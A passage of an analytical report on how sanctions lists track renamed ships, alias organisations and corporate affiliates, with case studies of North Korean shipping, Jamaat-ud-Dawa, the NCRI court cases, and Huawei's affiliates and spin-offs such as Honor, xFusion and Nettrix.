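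In a copy of the committee's 2017 ship list from Panama's bank regulator, the Superintendencia de Bancos de Panamá, ship 8909575 appears as the Blue Nouvelle, the Greenlight and the Chong Bong, under the flags of Kiribati, Cambodia and North Korea. It had also had several radio call signs. A search for any one of the names could have missed the other two, but the ship's number links all three.

On 21 March 2016, less than three weeks after the resolution, the committee took four ships off the list, including the Jin Teng. China had asked for this after securing assurances that the ships would not use North Korean crews. According to Marine Link's *UN North Korea Sanctions on 4 Black-listed Ships Lifted* (2016), China's ambassador said the ships had turned out not to be OMM's. The committee's notice, the United Nations' *Security Council Committee Established Pursuant to Resolution 1718 (2006)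 Removes Names of* (2016), instead cites unspecified "new measures" that gave the committee confidence that OMM did not run them. The notice leaves unclear whether the Council had listed the wrong ships or something had changed since.

The committee removed five more ships in December, again after Chinese assurances about crews, according to Reuters' *Ships Off UN Blacklist After China Promises to Halt Use of North*. That left 22 of the original 31 on the list. An IMO number identifies a listed ship but not who controls it, and for that the committee still relied on what governments told it.

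Later resolutions made control matter less. According to OpenSanctions' *1718 Designated Vessels List*, ships can now be listed for their part in prohibited activities, whoever owns them, and can lose their flag or port access. Selling such a ship to a new company does not lift the restriction.

### What a permanent number can and cannot do

The same shipping database also numbers companies. Haejin is 5814866 and Yongjin is 5814883. These numbers did not connect the two firms to OMM, because a new company receives a new number. North Korea could create 13 new shipowners in a few months, but ships are expensive, take a long time to replace and have to enter ports where officials can look at them, so a ship's number was useful.

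The Panel reported in 2017 that North Korea had responded to the ship listings with methods that included identity fraud. One former OMM ship stopped broadcasting its identifying numbers, according to NK News' *North Korean ship obscured identity to evade sanctions*. The Macho Queen, a tanker under US sanctions, reappeared as the Lavin with the IMO number of a ship scrapped in 2018, according to Lloyd's List. The most expensive method, described in Lloyd's List's *UN calls for more robust monitoring of subterfuge shipping*, is to physically alter a ship so that it can obtain a new number as if it were a different vessel. C4ADS's *Unmasked* (2021) calls an identity obtained through such fraud a "shell identity", by analogy with a shell company.

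These tricks weaken the case for permanent identifiers but do not defeat it. Rebuilding a ship's profile in a yard costs far more than registering a company, and it leaves witnesses. A tanker that uses a scrapped ship's number can also be caught, but only if someone checks the scrapping records.

### The end of the Panel

The Panel did most of that work for the North Korea sanctions. It could not compel answers, and in the year to February 2016 it sent 748 requests for information and received 215 responses. But it had UN standing, and its reports went to the committee that could act on them.

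The North Korea sanctions remain in force until the Council lifts them, but the Panel's mandate expired each year unless the Council renewed it. Russia could therefore end the official monitoring of the sanctions with one veto, though it could not repeal them alone. It vetoed the renewal on 28 March 2024, when thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The Panel, which had been looking into reports of North Korean arms shipments to Russia, closed at the end of April.

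In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, announced a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. It published its first report, on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, in May 2025. The team can collect and publish the same kind of evidence as the Panel did, and it does not need Russia's consent to continue. But it is not a UN body, and neither China nor Russia belongs to it. If the team shows that a new company is running a listed firm's ships, China and Russia must still agree before that company can be added to the UN list.

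### Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jamaat-ud-Dawa

A renamed organisation cannot be identified by a hull number, as a ship can. Pakistan banned the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba in January 2002. By then its founder, Hafiz Saeed, had formally left it and was leading Jamaat-ud-Dawa, which presented itself as a charity. The al-Qaida and Taliban committee listed Lashkar in May 2005 but did not add Jamaat-ud-Dawa until 10 December 2008, two weeks after gunmen attacked Mumbai.

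The committee acted on requests from India and the United States, according to domain-b's *UN imposes sanctions on L-e-T leading lights and front Jamaat-ud-Dawa*. It added Jamaat-ud-Dawa to Lashkar's entry as an alias instead of giving it a separate entry. The committee therefore only had to agree that the charity and the militant group were the same organisation, without making a fresh case about the charity's conduct. Unlike the aliases on the US Entity List, this one belonged to a body that claimed to be separate.

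The UN's authority had some influence in Pakistan. Officials there said on the day of the decision that they would act against Jamaat-ud-Dawa if the UN declared it a terrorist group, according to the Long War Journal's *UN declares Jamaat-ud-Dawa a terrorist front group* (2008). Lasting action took much longer. The committee added another of the network's charities, the Falah-i-Insaniat Foundation, as an alias in 2012, and Pakistan put both charities on its own list of banned organisations only in 2019. Saeed has been serving a 78-year sentence for financing terrorism since February 2020, according to an amended entry from the UN Security Council (2023).

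The 2008 entry for Lashkar, in the United Nations' *Security Council Al-Qaida and Taliban Sanctions Committee Adds Names of Four Individuals* (2008), gives 26 alternative names, eleven of them versions of "Jamaat-ud-Dawa", but no address or registration number. Saeed's own entry, approved the same day, includes his national identity number, which a bank can match to a customer however the name is spelt. For the organisation, a bank can only compare spellings. If the people behind it choose an entirely new name, the bank cannot use the list to identify it until someone notices the change.

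A list of names can also mistakenly include one organisation twice. The committee listed the Al Rashid Trust in October 2001 and the Aid Organization of the Ulema, Pakistan, in April 2002. It established that they were one organisation and merged the entries only in October 2008.

### How US courts test an alias

American judges have explained more fully than the UN committee when one organisation is an alias of another. A 1996 law lets the Secretary of State designate foreign terrorist organisations. Banks may have to freeze a designated group's assets, and at the time of their rulings, anyone who knowingly gave such a group money could go to prison for up to fifteen years.

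The State Department designated the Mojahedin-e Khalq (MEK), an Iranian opposition group, a terrorist organisation in 1997. Two years later it added the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI) as an alias. The NCRI called itself an umbrella organisation for Iranian dissidents, with the MEK as one of many members. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the alias finding on the evidence then before it. The court reasoned that if the NCRI is the MEK, and the MEK is a terrorist organisation, then the NCRI is one too. But it also ruled that the department had violated the two groups' right to due process and had to let them see and answer the unclassified evidence.

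When the NCRI returned to court, it argued that A did not equal B, because even the State Department accepted that the two groups were not "one and the same". Writing for the court in *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2004), John Roberts, now Chief Justice of the United States, rejected that argument. He borrowed a test from the law of agency, under which one party can be responsible for another that acts for it. He held that an organisation is an alias at least when another "so dominates and controls" it that it is no longer meaningfully independent. Otherwise, a designated group could set up a separate company, which Roberts called "FTO Fundraiser, Inc.", and collect donations through it until the government designated that company too.

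Although it is called an alias rule, this is a control test. It doesn't depend on shareholdings, so it can apply to a political movement or a charity as easily as to a company, but someone has to judge the evidence. In this case the FBI had searched a house in Virginia and found the two groups' papers mixed together, with bank records, signed blank cheques and letterheads that gave the same French address. Massoud Rajavi led both groups. The strongest evidence was a chart of the "Iranian Resistance" that described the NCRI as its political branch. Close allies might also share leaders and offices, but the chart is hard to reconcile with the NCRI being an independent umbrella organisation.

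But the court did not decide whether the MEK actually controlled the NCRI. The law allowed it to ask only whether the Secretary had enough information to reach that conclusion. Because the court had already upheld the finding once, the NCRI also had to show that the new material established its independence. It submitted many affidavits, but the department was free to prefer the FBI's account.

The judges also read classified evidence that the NCRI was not allowed to see. Roberts wrote that the public evidence alone was sufficient "by a comfortable margin", so the outcome did not depend on the classified evidence, but in another case it could. An organisation can hardly disprove control if it doesn't know which meeting, payment or informant the government is relying on. And when the evidence is thin, a court that asks only whether the Secretary had enough evidence will catch few mistakes.

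On 24 September 2001, the State Department told the NCRI that it could not yet determine whether the group was an alias of the MEK. Eleven days later it renewed the alias designation anyway, and the NCRI bore the full consequences throughout the department's review, which lasted until May 2003. In August 2003, the department also added the NCRI as an alias under a separate order on terrorist financing. The department's *Designation of National Council of Resistance and National Council of Resistance of* (2003) extended the measure to the NCRI's American office and all its other offices worldwide. The department did not remove the NCRI from the terrorist list until September 2012, when it removed the MEK itself.

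The NCRI had an office in Washington, which gave it a claim to constitutional protection. Two Irish groups that the State Department had designated as aliases of the Real IRA asked for the same chance to see and answer the evidence, but the department refused. The D.C. Circuit sided with the department in *32 County Sovereignty Committee, et al. v. Department of State* because the groups had not shown that they had any property or presence in the United States.

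## Huawei: naming affiliates one at a time

The US case against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, also began with an organisation that claimed to be independent. Skycom Tech was a Hong Kong company that did most of its business in Iran. Huawei told its banks that Skycom was a local partner, but American prosecutors alleged that Huawei ran it.

### Skycom

Huawei's parent company owned Skycom through a subsidiary until November 2007, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2019). The subsidiary then transferred its Skycom shares to a supposed outsider that Huawei controlled. Prosecutors alleged that Huawei kept using Skycom to obtain American goods and banking services for its Iranian business. If Skycom was caught breaking the law, Huawei could claim it hadn't known.

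Reuters reported in late 2012 and early 2013 that Skycom had tried to sell embargoed American goods to Iran and that Huawei operated Skycom. Huawei then had to reassure its banks, and in August 2013 its chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, gave a bank executive a presentation that called the relationship "normal business cooperation". Meng had sat on Skycom's board until 2009, and the presentation said this was to monitor Skycom's compliance. The bank kept Huawei as a client until 2017. Between 2010 and 2014, the bank cleared more than $100 million of Skycom-related transactions through the United States.

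Canadian police arrested Meng in December 2018. Prosecutors dropped her case under a 2021 deal that let her go home. As part of the deal, she accepted a statement of facts saying that Huawei controlled Skycom. In July 2025 Judge Ann Donnelly refused to dismiss the charges against Huawei, according to Engadget's *US judge rules Huawei must answer criminal charges about alleged Iran deal*. The trial opened in Brooklyn in September 2026.

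On 24 November 2026 the jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts (Freifeld, 2026, *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business*). The convictions were for charges including bank fraud, sanctions violations and conspiring to steal trade secrets. The jury acquitted Huawei of racketeering conspiracy and conspiring to obstruct justice. Sentencing is due on 14 September 2027 (IANS, 2026, *US jury convicts Huawei of Iran sanctions violations*).

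Huawei rejects the convictions and plans to appeal. Its lawyers argued that prosecutors had built a grand conspiracy out of misconduct by a few of its more than 200,000 employees (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*). On Iran, the defence drew on days of testimony about the money trail from Skycom, "or lack thereof" (Law360, *Iran Money Trail Takes Center Stage At Huawei's RICO Trial*).

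The jury gave no reasons for its verdict, but jurors who believed that Skycom was an independent company would have found it hard to convict Huawei on the Iran counts. The verdict came nineteen years after the share transfer, and an appeals court may still overturn it.

### The listings of 2019 and 2020

BIS needed much less proof to list Huawei. It did so on 16 May 2019, less than four months after the indictment, which it cited as reasonable cause. The notice, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), also listed 68 affiliates in 26 countries and territories outside the United States.

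The notice mentions that at least one foreign affiliate had allegedly taken part in Huawei's crimes, but it makes no specific accusation against any of the 68. BIS listed them because of their relationship with Huawei, reasoning that without a licence requirement for them, "Huawei would seek to use these entities to evade the restrictions imposed" on it. The regulation allows a listing based on a significant risk of future involvement.

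Under the legally distinct standard, BIS had little choice but to name Huawei's affiliates individually. An entry for Huawei alone would have left HiSilicon, the subsidiary that designs its chips, free to buy for itself. The same applies to every other company Huawei owns, including any it sets up later, but BIS can list only the ones it has identified.

It found more within three months, and again a year later.

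| Date | Affiliates added | Running total | How BIS entered them |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 68 | 68 | Separate entries |
| August 2019 | 46 | 114 | 19 inside Huawei's own entry, 27 separately |
| August 2020 | 38 | 152 | Further additions, with changes to four existing entries |

In August 2019 BIS also moved three affiliates from their own entries into Huawei's, and added another alias and four more addresses to that entry. A single entry can therefore contain several companies as well as several names for one company, so an exporter can't assume that two names in it belong to the same legal person. The licence requirement is the same either way. The format matters more to the committee, which must agree unanimously to change an existing entry.

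The August 2020 additions included many of Huawei's cloud computing businesses. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* presented the additions and a tighter rule on foreign-made chips as a way to stop Huawei from getting around the earlier controls.

BIS could not list Huawei's American subsidiaries in any of these notices because it cannot list US persons. Those subsidiaries include Huawei Device USA and Futurewei, both of which the Brooklyn jury convicted of conspiring to steal trade secrets.

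### What naming requires

To list an affiliate, BIS had to know that it existed, what it was called and that it belonged to Huawei. The link to Huawei was often the hardest of these to see from outside. Of the 68 affiliates in the May 2019 notice, 16 do not have "Huawei" in their names. They include several HiSilicon companies, Shanghai Mossel Trade, Shenzhen Legrit Technology, Xi'an Ruixin Investment and, in Taiwan, Xunwei Technologies. An exporter that searched its customer records for "Huawei" would have missed all 16.

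Two more, Proven Glory and Proven Honour, are British Virgin Islands companies that Huawei used to issue bonds. BIS listed them under the United Kingdom. Hua Ying Management in Hong Kong is also on the list. Reuters had identified it in 2013 as the Huawei affiliate that passed Skycom's shares to Canicula Holdings, the supposed outside buyer. Neither Canicula nor Skycom is among the 68.

Other names are easy to confuse. The parent company in Shenzhen is "Huawei Technologies Co., Ltd.", and an affiliate in Hong Kong is "Huawei Technologies Co. Ltd.", without the comma. There is also a Huawei Tech Investment Limited in Doha, a Huawei Tech. Investment Co., Limited in Hong Kong and a Huawei Technologies Investment Co. Ltd. in Amman. An exporter that receives an order from a company with almost the same name in another city has to work out whether the customer is a listed affiliate at a new address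 or a separate affiliate that BIS has not listed.

An address would help, but BIS did not always have one. For the Belgian, German, Japanese and Dutch affiliates, the notice gives only the country. It gives no company registration numbers, although most of these places assign them. A registration number would have settled whether a customer was the company BIS meant, but it would not have revealed a new subsidiary, just as the numbers of new shipowners did not connect them to OMM.

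Naming affiliates one at a time is laborious, but the best argument for it is that it lets BIS be selective. Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under President Biden, told an audience in 2025 that goods may pose a danger if they go to one division of a company but not if they go to another, according to The Wire China. BIS made little use of that freedom with Huawei. Its first Huawei notice applied the same licence requirement and presumption of denial to every company it listed, including the chip designer HiSilicon, a training school and a small-loan company.

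### How many it missed

No published count gives the exact share of Huawei's group on the list. The Wire China put the number of listed subsidiaries at more than 140, close to the 152 affiliates in the three notices. It also found that Huawei had over 120 subsidiaries outside China, and that BIS had listed dozens of them but missed many others.

The article also cites company records showing that Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, together had more than 130 majority-owned subsidiaries that a 50 percent rule could affect. This total presumably excludes companies already on the list, since BIS had listed more subsidiaries than that for Huawei alone.

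The problem is clearer with SMIC than with Huawei because the dates are known. BIS listed SMIC in December 2020 with ten subsidiaries, and added two more under the Biden administration. Two of the largest companies in the group, with combined registered capital of $10.5 billion, did not exist when BIS listed SMIC. A third, with registered capital of $5 billion, was days old. All three were still unlisted when the article appeared in 2025. BIS could easily have found companies of that size, though it may have had reasons not to list them.

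### A rule about chips

By early 2020 the listing had a larger gap, unrelated to affiliates, in its coverage of foreign-made chips. An Entity List entry restricts items subject to US export rules, and a chip made in Taiwan usually was not. It generally came under those rules only if controlled American content made up more than 25 percent of its value. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, therefore kept making HiSilicon's designs for a year after BIS listed both Huawei and HiSilicon.

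The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in May 2020 with an interim rule that extended the foreign direct product rule, which applies US controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. The extension applied to companies whose Entity List entries carried a marker called footnote 1, which BIS gave to Huawei and its listed affiliates.

At first, the rule covered only chips that Huawei or another footnote 1 company had designed. Huawei could still buy standard chips from other designers, such as Taiwan's MediaTek, even if the factory used American machines. BIS removed that limit in August 2020. Since then a chipmaker outside the United States has had to work through the rule as follows:

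1. It checks how it made the chip. The rule can apply if the chip is the direct product of specified American software or technology, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is. Almost every advanced chip factory uses machines from American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, so almost every advanced chip meets this condition.
2. It checks who is involved in the sale. A footnote 1 company may be the purchaser, a consignee or the end-user. The condition also holds if the chip will go into a part or a piece of equipment that such a company makes, buys or orders.
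3. It checks whether it knows of that involvement, under the same broad definition of knowledge that applies to sales through fronts.
4. If all these conditions hold, it needs a licence from BIS, even if it is not American and the chip never enters the United States.

The rule's product test excludes very few advanced chips, so whether a sale is permitted depends on the customer. A Taiwanese factory can make a processor for a carmaker without a licence under this rule, but it needs one to make the same processor for Huawei on the same machines.

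The footnote 1 rule is also weaker than an ordinary listing in one respect, because it covers a foreign-made chip only when the seller knows where the chip is going. Ignorance can therefore be a complete defence. If HiSilicon gives its design to an unlisted firm that orders the chips in its own name, and the factory has no reason to suspect Huawei's involvement, the factory does not need a licence under this rule.

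### What the restrictions cost Huawei

TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei after the May rule and made its last shipments in mid-September 2020.

| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | US restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721.2 | No listing yet |
| 2019 | 858.8 | BIS lists Huawei in May |
| 2020 | 891.4 | BIS restricts foreign-made chips in May and again in August |
| 2021 | 636.8 | First full year without TSMC |
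| 2022 | 642.3 | Restrictions continue |
| 2023 | 704.2 | Restrictions continue |
| 2024 | 862.1 | Commerce revokes some suppliers' licences |

Huawei's revenue grew by 19 percent in the year of the listing and fell by 29 percent in 2021. The consumer division, which sells phones, lost about half its revenue that year. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said in 2021 that the company was losing $30 billion to $40 billion a year in phone sales.

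The timing suggests that losing TSMC hurt Huawei far more than the listing of its affiliates did, but the comparison is imperfect. Huawei had stockpiled chips, and a temporary licence let suppliers keep supporting existing networks and phones until August 2020, so some effects of the 2019 listing were delayed. Part of the fall in 2021 also reflects the sale of the phone brand Honor in November 2020.

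BIS also eased the restrictions by licensing a great deal of trade despite a presumption of denial. Reuters reported that BIS approved 113 licences, worth about $61 billion, for Huawei's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021. That total is the value of the sales BIS allowed, not of goods delivered. In May 2024, Commerce revoked licences held by Intel and Qualcomm.

By the end of 2024 Huawei had recovered most of its lost revenue. It has also moved further into chipmaking, and Sisak and Neumeister describe it as an important Chinese alternative to Nvidia, the American market leader in AI chips. The restrictions cost Huawei heavily for several years but failed to keep it out of chipmaking.

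### The chip factories

After losing TSMC as a supplier, Huawei needed factories in China equipped with foreign machines. SMIC could make some of Huawei's chips. In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an SMIC-made processor more advanced than many in Washington had thought SMIC could produce. But SMIC was also on the Entity List, so buying equipment through it was difficult.

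That same month, Bloomberg reported that the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body for American chip companies, had warned its members that Huawei was assembling a network of chip factories under other companies' names. The association said Huawei had acquired at least two existing plants and was building three more, with about $30 billion in state support. A supplier could therefore sell American equipment to these factories without realising that it was helping Huawei.

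One of the companies was Pengxinwei, a chip manufacturer in Shenzhen, where Huawei has its headquarters. Bloomberg had reported in October 2022 that a former Huawei executive ran it, and BIS listed it that December. In December 2024, BIS listed two more Shenzhen companies, SwaySure, which makes memory chips, and SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking machines. The same group of 140 additions included two other chip manufacturers linked to Huawei, Pensun and Qingdao Si'En.

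BIS listed SwaySure sixteen months after the association's public warning. Until then, suppliers could sell it ordinary equipment without an Entity List licence, but separate controls from October 2022 restricted the most advanced machines for chip factories anywhere in China, whoever owned the factory.

The public evidence for the tie to Huawei is substantial but indirect. Bloomberg traced money behind several of the companies to an investment fund of the Shenzhen city government. In 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of three new sites near one another in the city and attributed the sites to Huawei, SiCarrier and SwaySure. People familiar with the companies told the newspaper that Huawei had helped SiCarrier and SwaySure with investment, staff and technology. Huawei denied the connection.

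Former employees, a common location and a shared public investor would not prove control on their own. Shenzhen has many former Huawei engineers, and a city government may back several local chip companies for its own reasons. The accounts of shared staff and technology are stronger evidence, but they come from unnamed people. Together, the reports easily support a reasonable suspicion, which is about what BIS needs for a listing, but they lack the detail of the prosecutors' account of share transfers and bank presentations in the Skycom case.

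If the city fund holds the shares and Huawei holds none, a 50 percent ownership rule does not extend Huawei's entry to these companies, however closely they work with Huawei. BIS would have to show that they were acting for Huawei or list them by name, and it listed them by name.

### Sophgo and TSMC

Huawei also appears to have regained access to TSMC's factories through another company's orders. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronic products apart, found a chip made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. TSMC had officially stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier.

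TSMC reported the discovery to the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the chip in the Huawei processor. Sophgo had ties to Bitmain, a large maker of bitcoin-mining machines. It was not on the Entity List and had no known ownership link to Huawei. Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, and that it had given TSMC a report to prove it. BIS listed Sophgo in January 2025.

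By then Huawei had probably obtained millions of TSMC-made chips. Citing government officials, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, estimated nearly three million. Neither figure is an audited count, but even two million chips would have made up a large share of Huawei's AI processors for a year or more.

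Searching the Entity List for Sophgo or its shareholders would have found nothing, but the order itself provided useful evidence. TSMC had manufactured Huawei's first Ascend 910 in 2019, so it knew what a Huawei AI processor looked like. Sophgo, a company with roots in bitcoin mining, later asked for a large AI chip in quantities that implied a major buyer. TSMC has not published what it asked Sophgo about the final customer, so outsiders can't tell whether it overlooked warning signs or received convincing false answers.

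The distinction matters under the footnote 1 rule, which depends on the seller's knowledge. It matters less under a control BIS introduced in October 2022, which requires a licence to send chips above a certain performance level to China, whoever the buyer is. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

In January 2025 BIS also changed what a chip factory has to assume about an unfamiliar customer. Under the new rule, the factory had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted AI processor unless it had grounds to think otherwise. It had such grounds if the designer was on a list of approved companies, or if a trusted packaging firm, which encloses the finished chip, confirmed that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

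The factory could apply the transistor limit without finding out who was behind the designer. The list of approved designers also reversed the Entity List's default treatment of unknown companies. A company that BIS has never heard of can buy under the Entity List until BIS lists it, but the 2025 rule restricted an unknown designer of advanced chips from the start, until it showed that it, or its chip, was acceptable. This requirement applied to honest start-ups as well as to fronts for Huawei.

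## Honor, xFusion and Nettrix: companies that came out of listed firms

The origins of Honor, xFusion and Nettrix were public, whereas an exporter could not have learned from any list who was behind Sophgo's order. Huawei sold its phone brand Honor in 2020 and the server business that became xFusion in 2021. Executives of Sugon, a supercomputer maker on the Entity List, left in 2019 to found Nettrix. All three companies could then buy ordinary American chips without an Entity List licence.

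A divestment is a sale in which a listed firm gives up a business for good to new owners. A re-founding is when the firm's people leave and build a similar company elsewhere. Both are legal, but either can be a cover for evasion if the listed firm still benefits, for example because the new company passes chips back to it or follows its instructions. Outsiders have difficulty telling an honest successor from a cover, since both may have the old firm's managers, engineers and customers.

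### Honor

Huawei sold Honor in November 2020, saying it could no longer buy the components the brand needed. Two state-backed investors tied to Shenzhen's city government had formed the buyer, Shenzhen Zhixin New Information Technology, according to The Washington Post's *Former Huawei smartphone unit faces a blacklist* (2021). Android Central's *Honor faces potential U.S. economic ban in spite of Huawei spin-off* describes the buyer as a consortium of more than 30 companies. Both accounts can be right if the city's investors were part of a larger group. Huawei said it would hold no shares in the new Honor and take no part in running it.

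Honor kept many of the same people after it separated from Huawei. George Zhao, its president under Huawei, became chief executive of the independent company, and Chinese media reported that other Huawei executives and engineers also moved there.

American suppliers soon resumed business with Honor. Qualcomm's chief executive told investors in July 2021 that the company was supplying technology for three new Honor phones. Honor's Magic 3 series, launched that August, used Qualcomm's Snapdragon 888 processors. Honor also regained access to Google's app store and partnered with Microsoft, according to Light Reading's *US government of two minds over blacklisting Honor* (2021). None of these companies needed an Entity List licence, because Honor was not on the list.

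### The campaign to list it

On 6 August 2021, fourteen House Republicans led by Michael McCaul asked the Commerce Department to list Honor. In their letter, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2021), they noted that Honor had reportedly accounted for a third of the phone chips Huawei imported. They said Shenzhen's government was Honor's majority owner and argued that the Chinese state had arranged the sale of Honor to rescue a strategic company from US controls. They concluded that American technology would still reach the same state-backed industry, and they wanted officials to look at "networks and ecosystems" instead of individual companies.

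Republican senators led by Marco Rubio followed in October. In their letter, they described Honor as effectively an arm of the Chinese Communist Party (Senator Rubio's office, 2021). *Rubio calls on Biden administration to blacklist Huawei spin-off Honor* (Alper, 2021) reported that they considered the company a threat to national security.

The House letter made a reasonable case that the buyers wanted to save Honor from the sanctions, but it offered no evidence that Honor was supplying Huawei or taking orders from it. Its argument about state ownership would also apply to many other companies. In 2026 The Wire China found that Chinese government bodies held stakes of more than 10 percent in at least 17 of Nvidia's partners in China. Even if state backing were enough for a listing, BIS would have to decide which of these companies mattered, and the letter provides little basis for that decision.

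Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group told The Washington Post that it was hard to portray a mobile phone maker as a national security threat. US officials had mostly worried about Huawei's network equipment, which Honor did not make. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thought Congress was obsessed with Huawei but still considered listing Honor justified, because it had belonged to a "well-investigated bad actor". Other experts disagreed and wanted evidence that Honor was diverting American chips to Huawei or that Huawei was paying for Honor's purchases.

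The departments on the End-User Review Committee also disagreed. In September 2021, career staff at Defense and Energy supported a listing, while staff at Commerce and State opposed it, according to people who described the confidential process to The Washington Post. The question then went to political appointees at the four departments.

Adding an entry takes a majority vote, so a two-two split is not enough. But if BIS had named Honor as a Huawei affiliate before the sale in November 2020, the same split would have kept it on the list, because removal takes a unanimous vote.

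Commerce told Congress very little about its reasoning. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Oversight Request Renewal* (2023), the department answered the House letter on 20 September 2021 in just over a page, and the End-User Review Committee never gave the briefing members had requested.

BIS does not appear to have listed Honor since. By its own count, the company sold 2.573 million phones in China in October 2026, a 12.04 percent market share (EconoTimes' *HONOR Reports 12.04% China Share as Magic9 Series Sales Pass 500,000* (2026)). It also claimed the largest share of any Android brand. Li Jian now runs the company and is considering a new sub-brand, according to Yicai Global's *Honor Waits for Right Time to Launch Sub-Brand* (2026). Honor is seeking a stock market listing, and Kim (2026), in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, links that plan to a recovery in its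 phone sales.

### xFusion

Huawei's server business had the same problem as Honor. Its x86 servers, the standard type in most data centres, use processors mostly from Intel, and the listing had made these hard to get. At its peak the business brought in as much as 40 billion yuan (about $6.2 billion) a year, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Offloads Intel Chip-Based Server Business as US Sanctions Persist*.

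Company records showed on 5 November 2021 that a consortium from Henan province had taken over the Huawei subsidiary that ran its x86 server business, according to TechNode's *Huawei sells key server business as US sanctions continue* (2021). The new main shareholder, Henan Information Industry Investment, belonged to the provincial government's finance department. It had already been a partner of the server business, according to a Bloomberg report that TechCentral carried. The same report put the likely price at billions of yuan.

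The company, now called xFusion, took over maintenance of the servers that Huawei had already sold, as well as their software and documentation. xFusion tells customers in a notice on its support site that this does not mean it is related to Huawei. Huawei gave up the products that depended on American processors and kept the servers that use its own Kunpeng processors.

xFusion could buy ordinary Intel processors on the same basis as Honor could buy Qualcomm's. In fact, the legally distinct standard may have allowed such sales even before November 2021, if the Huawei subsidiary had no entry of its own and kept the processors. But BIS had been adding Huawei's affiliates by name, and an Intel salesperson would have had every reason to worry that a server subsidiary's chips would end up with its parent. The sale greatly reduced both risks.

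By 2026 The Wire China counted xFusion among Nvidia's listed partners in China, though Nvidia told the publication that partners do not necessarily receive Nvidia products. Government bodies owned 41 percent of xFusion, counting indirect stakes. One of its major investors was China Mobile, which is on a Treasury list of Chinese military-industrial companies. That list restricts American investment, not exports, so China Mobile's stake does not make xFusion a restricted buyer.

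xFusion has been preparing to sell shares to the public since January 2026, when it began a period of regulatory tutoring that precedes a Chinese stock market listing (Li, 2026, *Huawei spin-off xFusion launches IPO process, targets US$7bn revenue*). It cleared a review by the Shenzhen Stock Exchange in November for an offering of about $1.2 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI server maker xFusion clears review for $1.5b Shenzhen IPO* (2026). BIS does not appear to have listed xFusion either.

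This is slightly odd, because Triolo's argument about phones would not apply to a server maker. BIS has listed several Chinese server companies for building supercomputers with military uses. BIS would still need evidence about xFusion's own activities or customers, but the possible harm is easier to explain than with Honor.

### What a sale costs the listed firm

Whether these sales defeated the sanctions depends on their purpose. If the sanctions were meant to punish Huawei and stop it from evading them through affiliates, as BIS's 2019 notice suggests, a genuine sale is a success. Huawei lost a large phone brand and a server business that once brought in billions of dollars a year, and the buyers had no obvious reason to pass chips back to it.

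The House Republicans had the broader aim of keeping American technology from companies that serve the Chinese state, and for that purpose it made little difference whether Huawei or the city of Shenzhen owned Honor. Selling both businesses also gave Huawei money it could spend on developing its own chips. A friendly public owner might sell a business back once the restrictions end, although there is no sign that either buyer plans to.

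The Treasury accepted a divestment in the Rusal case and took the company off its list. If the US government listed every business that a restricted firm sold, restricted firms would have no reason to make a real sale. They might as well keep the business and rely on smuggling. Buyers would also stay away or pay very little if the restrictions came with the purchase.

The public evidence suggests that the sales of Honor and xFusion were more likely genuine divestments than evasion. Huawei sold both companies openly and denied keeping any stake or role in Honor, and xFusion says it has no connection to Huawei. Both denials come from interested parties, and neither company has given outsiders the kind of access OFAC had to Rusal's board minutes. But six years after the Honor sale, nobody has publicly shown that Huawei still runs Honor.

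### From Sugon to Nettrix

The evidence about Nettrix points more towards evasion. BIS listed Sugon on 24 June 2019 as one of three organisations leading China's work on exascale supercomputers. Sugon had publicly acknowledged that its computers had military users, according to BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019). In the same notice, BIS listed the chip company Hygon (spelled "Higon" there) because Sugon owned a majority of it, and also listed two companies in which Hygon held stakes.

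Sugon began to reorganise the following month. According to Asia Times, it sold its 30 percent stake in Suma, a server manufacturer, to a firm whose legal representative was Nie Hua, a senior vice president of Sugon. In December 2019, Qin Xiaoning led about 200 former Sugon employees in founding Nettrix. Until shortly before then, Qin had been the Sugon vice president in charge of systems products. Nettrix's chief technology officer and one of its vice presidents had each worked at Sugon for more than ten years.

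Nettrix grew quickly. By December 2022 it had more than a hundred suppliers, including Intel, Nvidia and Broadcom. In 2023 it became China's third-largest supplier of servers with graphics processors, the chips on which most AI models run. From October 2022 no Chinese buyer could legally buy some of Nvidia's most powerful chips, but Nettrix could still buy the less advanced ones.

In August 2024 the New York Times published an investigation based on interviews with more than 85 officials, executives and analysts, and on corporate records and visits to Chinese companies. Swanson and Fu, in *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, a shortened version, reported that Chinese executives had bypassed the restrictions by creating a new company that became one of the country's largest makers of AI servers. The full report named Nettrix. According to Asia Times' summary,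 it presented four main pieces of evidence:

- All of Nettrix's top executives had come from Sugon.
- They shared a complex in the city of Kunshan with Sugon and other companies belonging to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body.
- Nettrix had sold servers to several of Sugon's customers.
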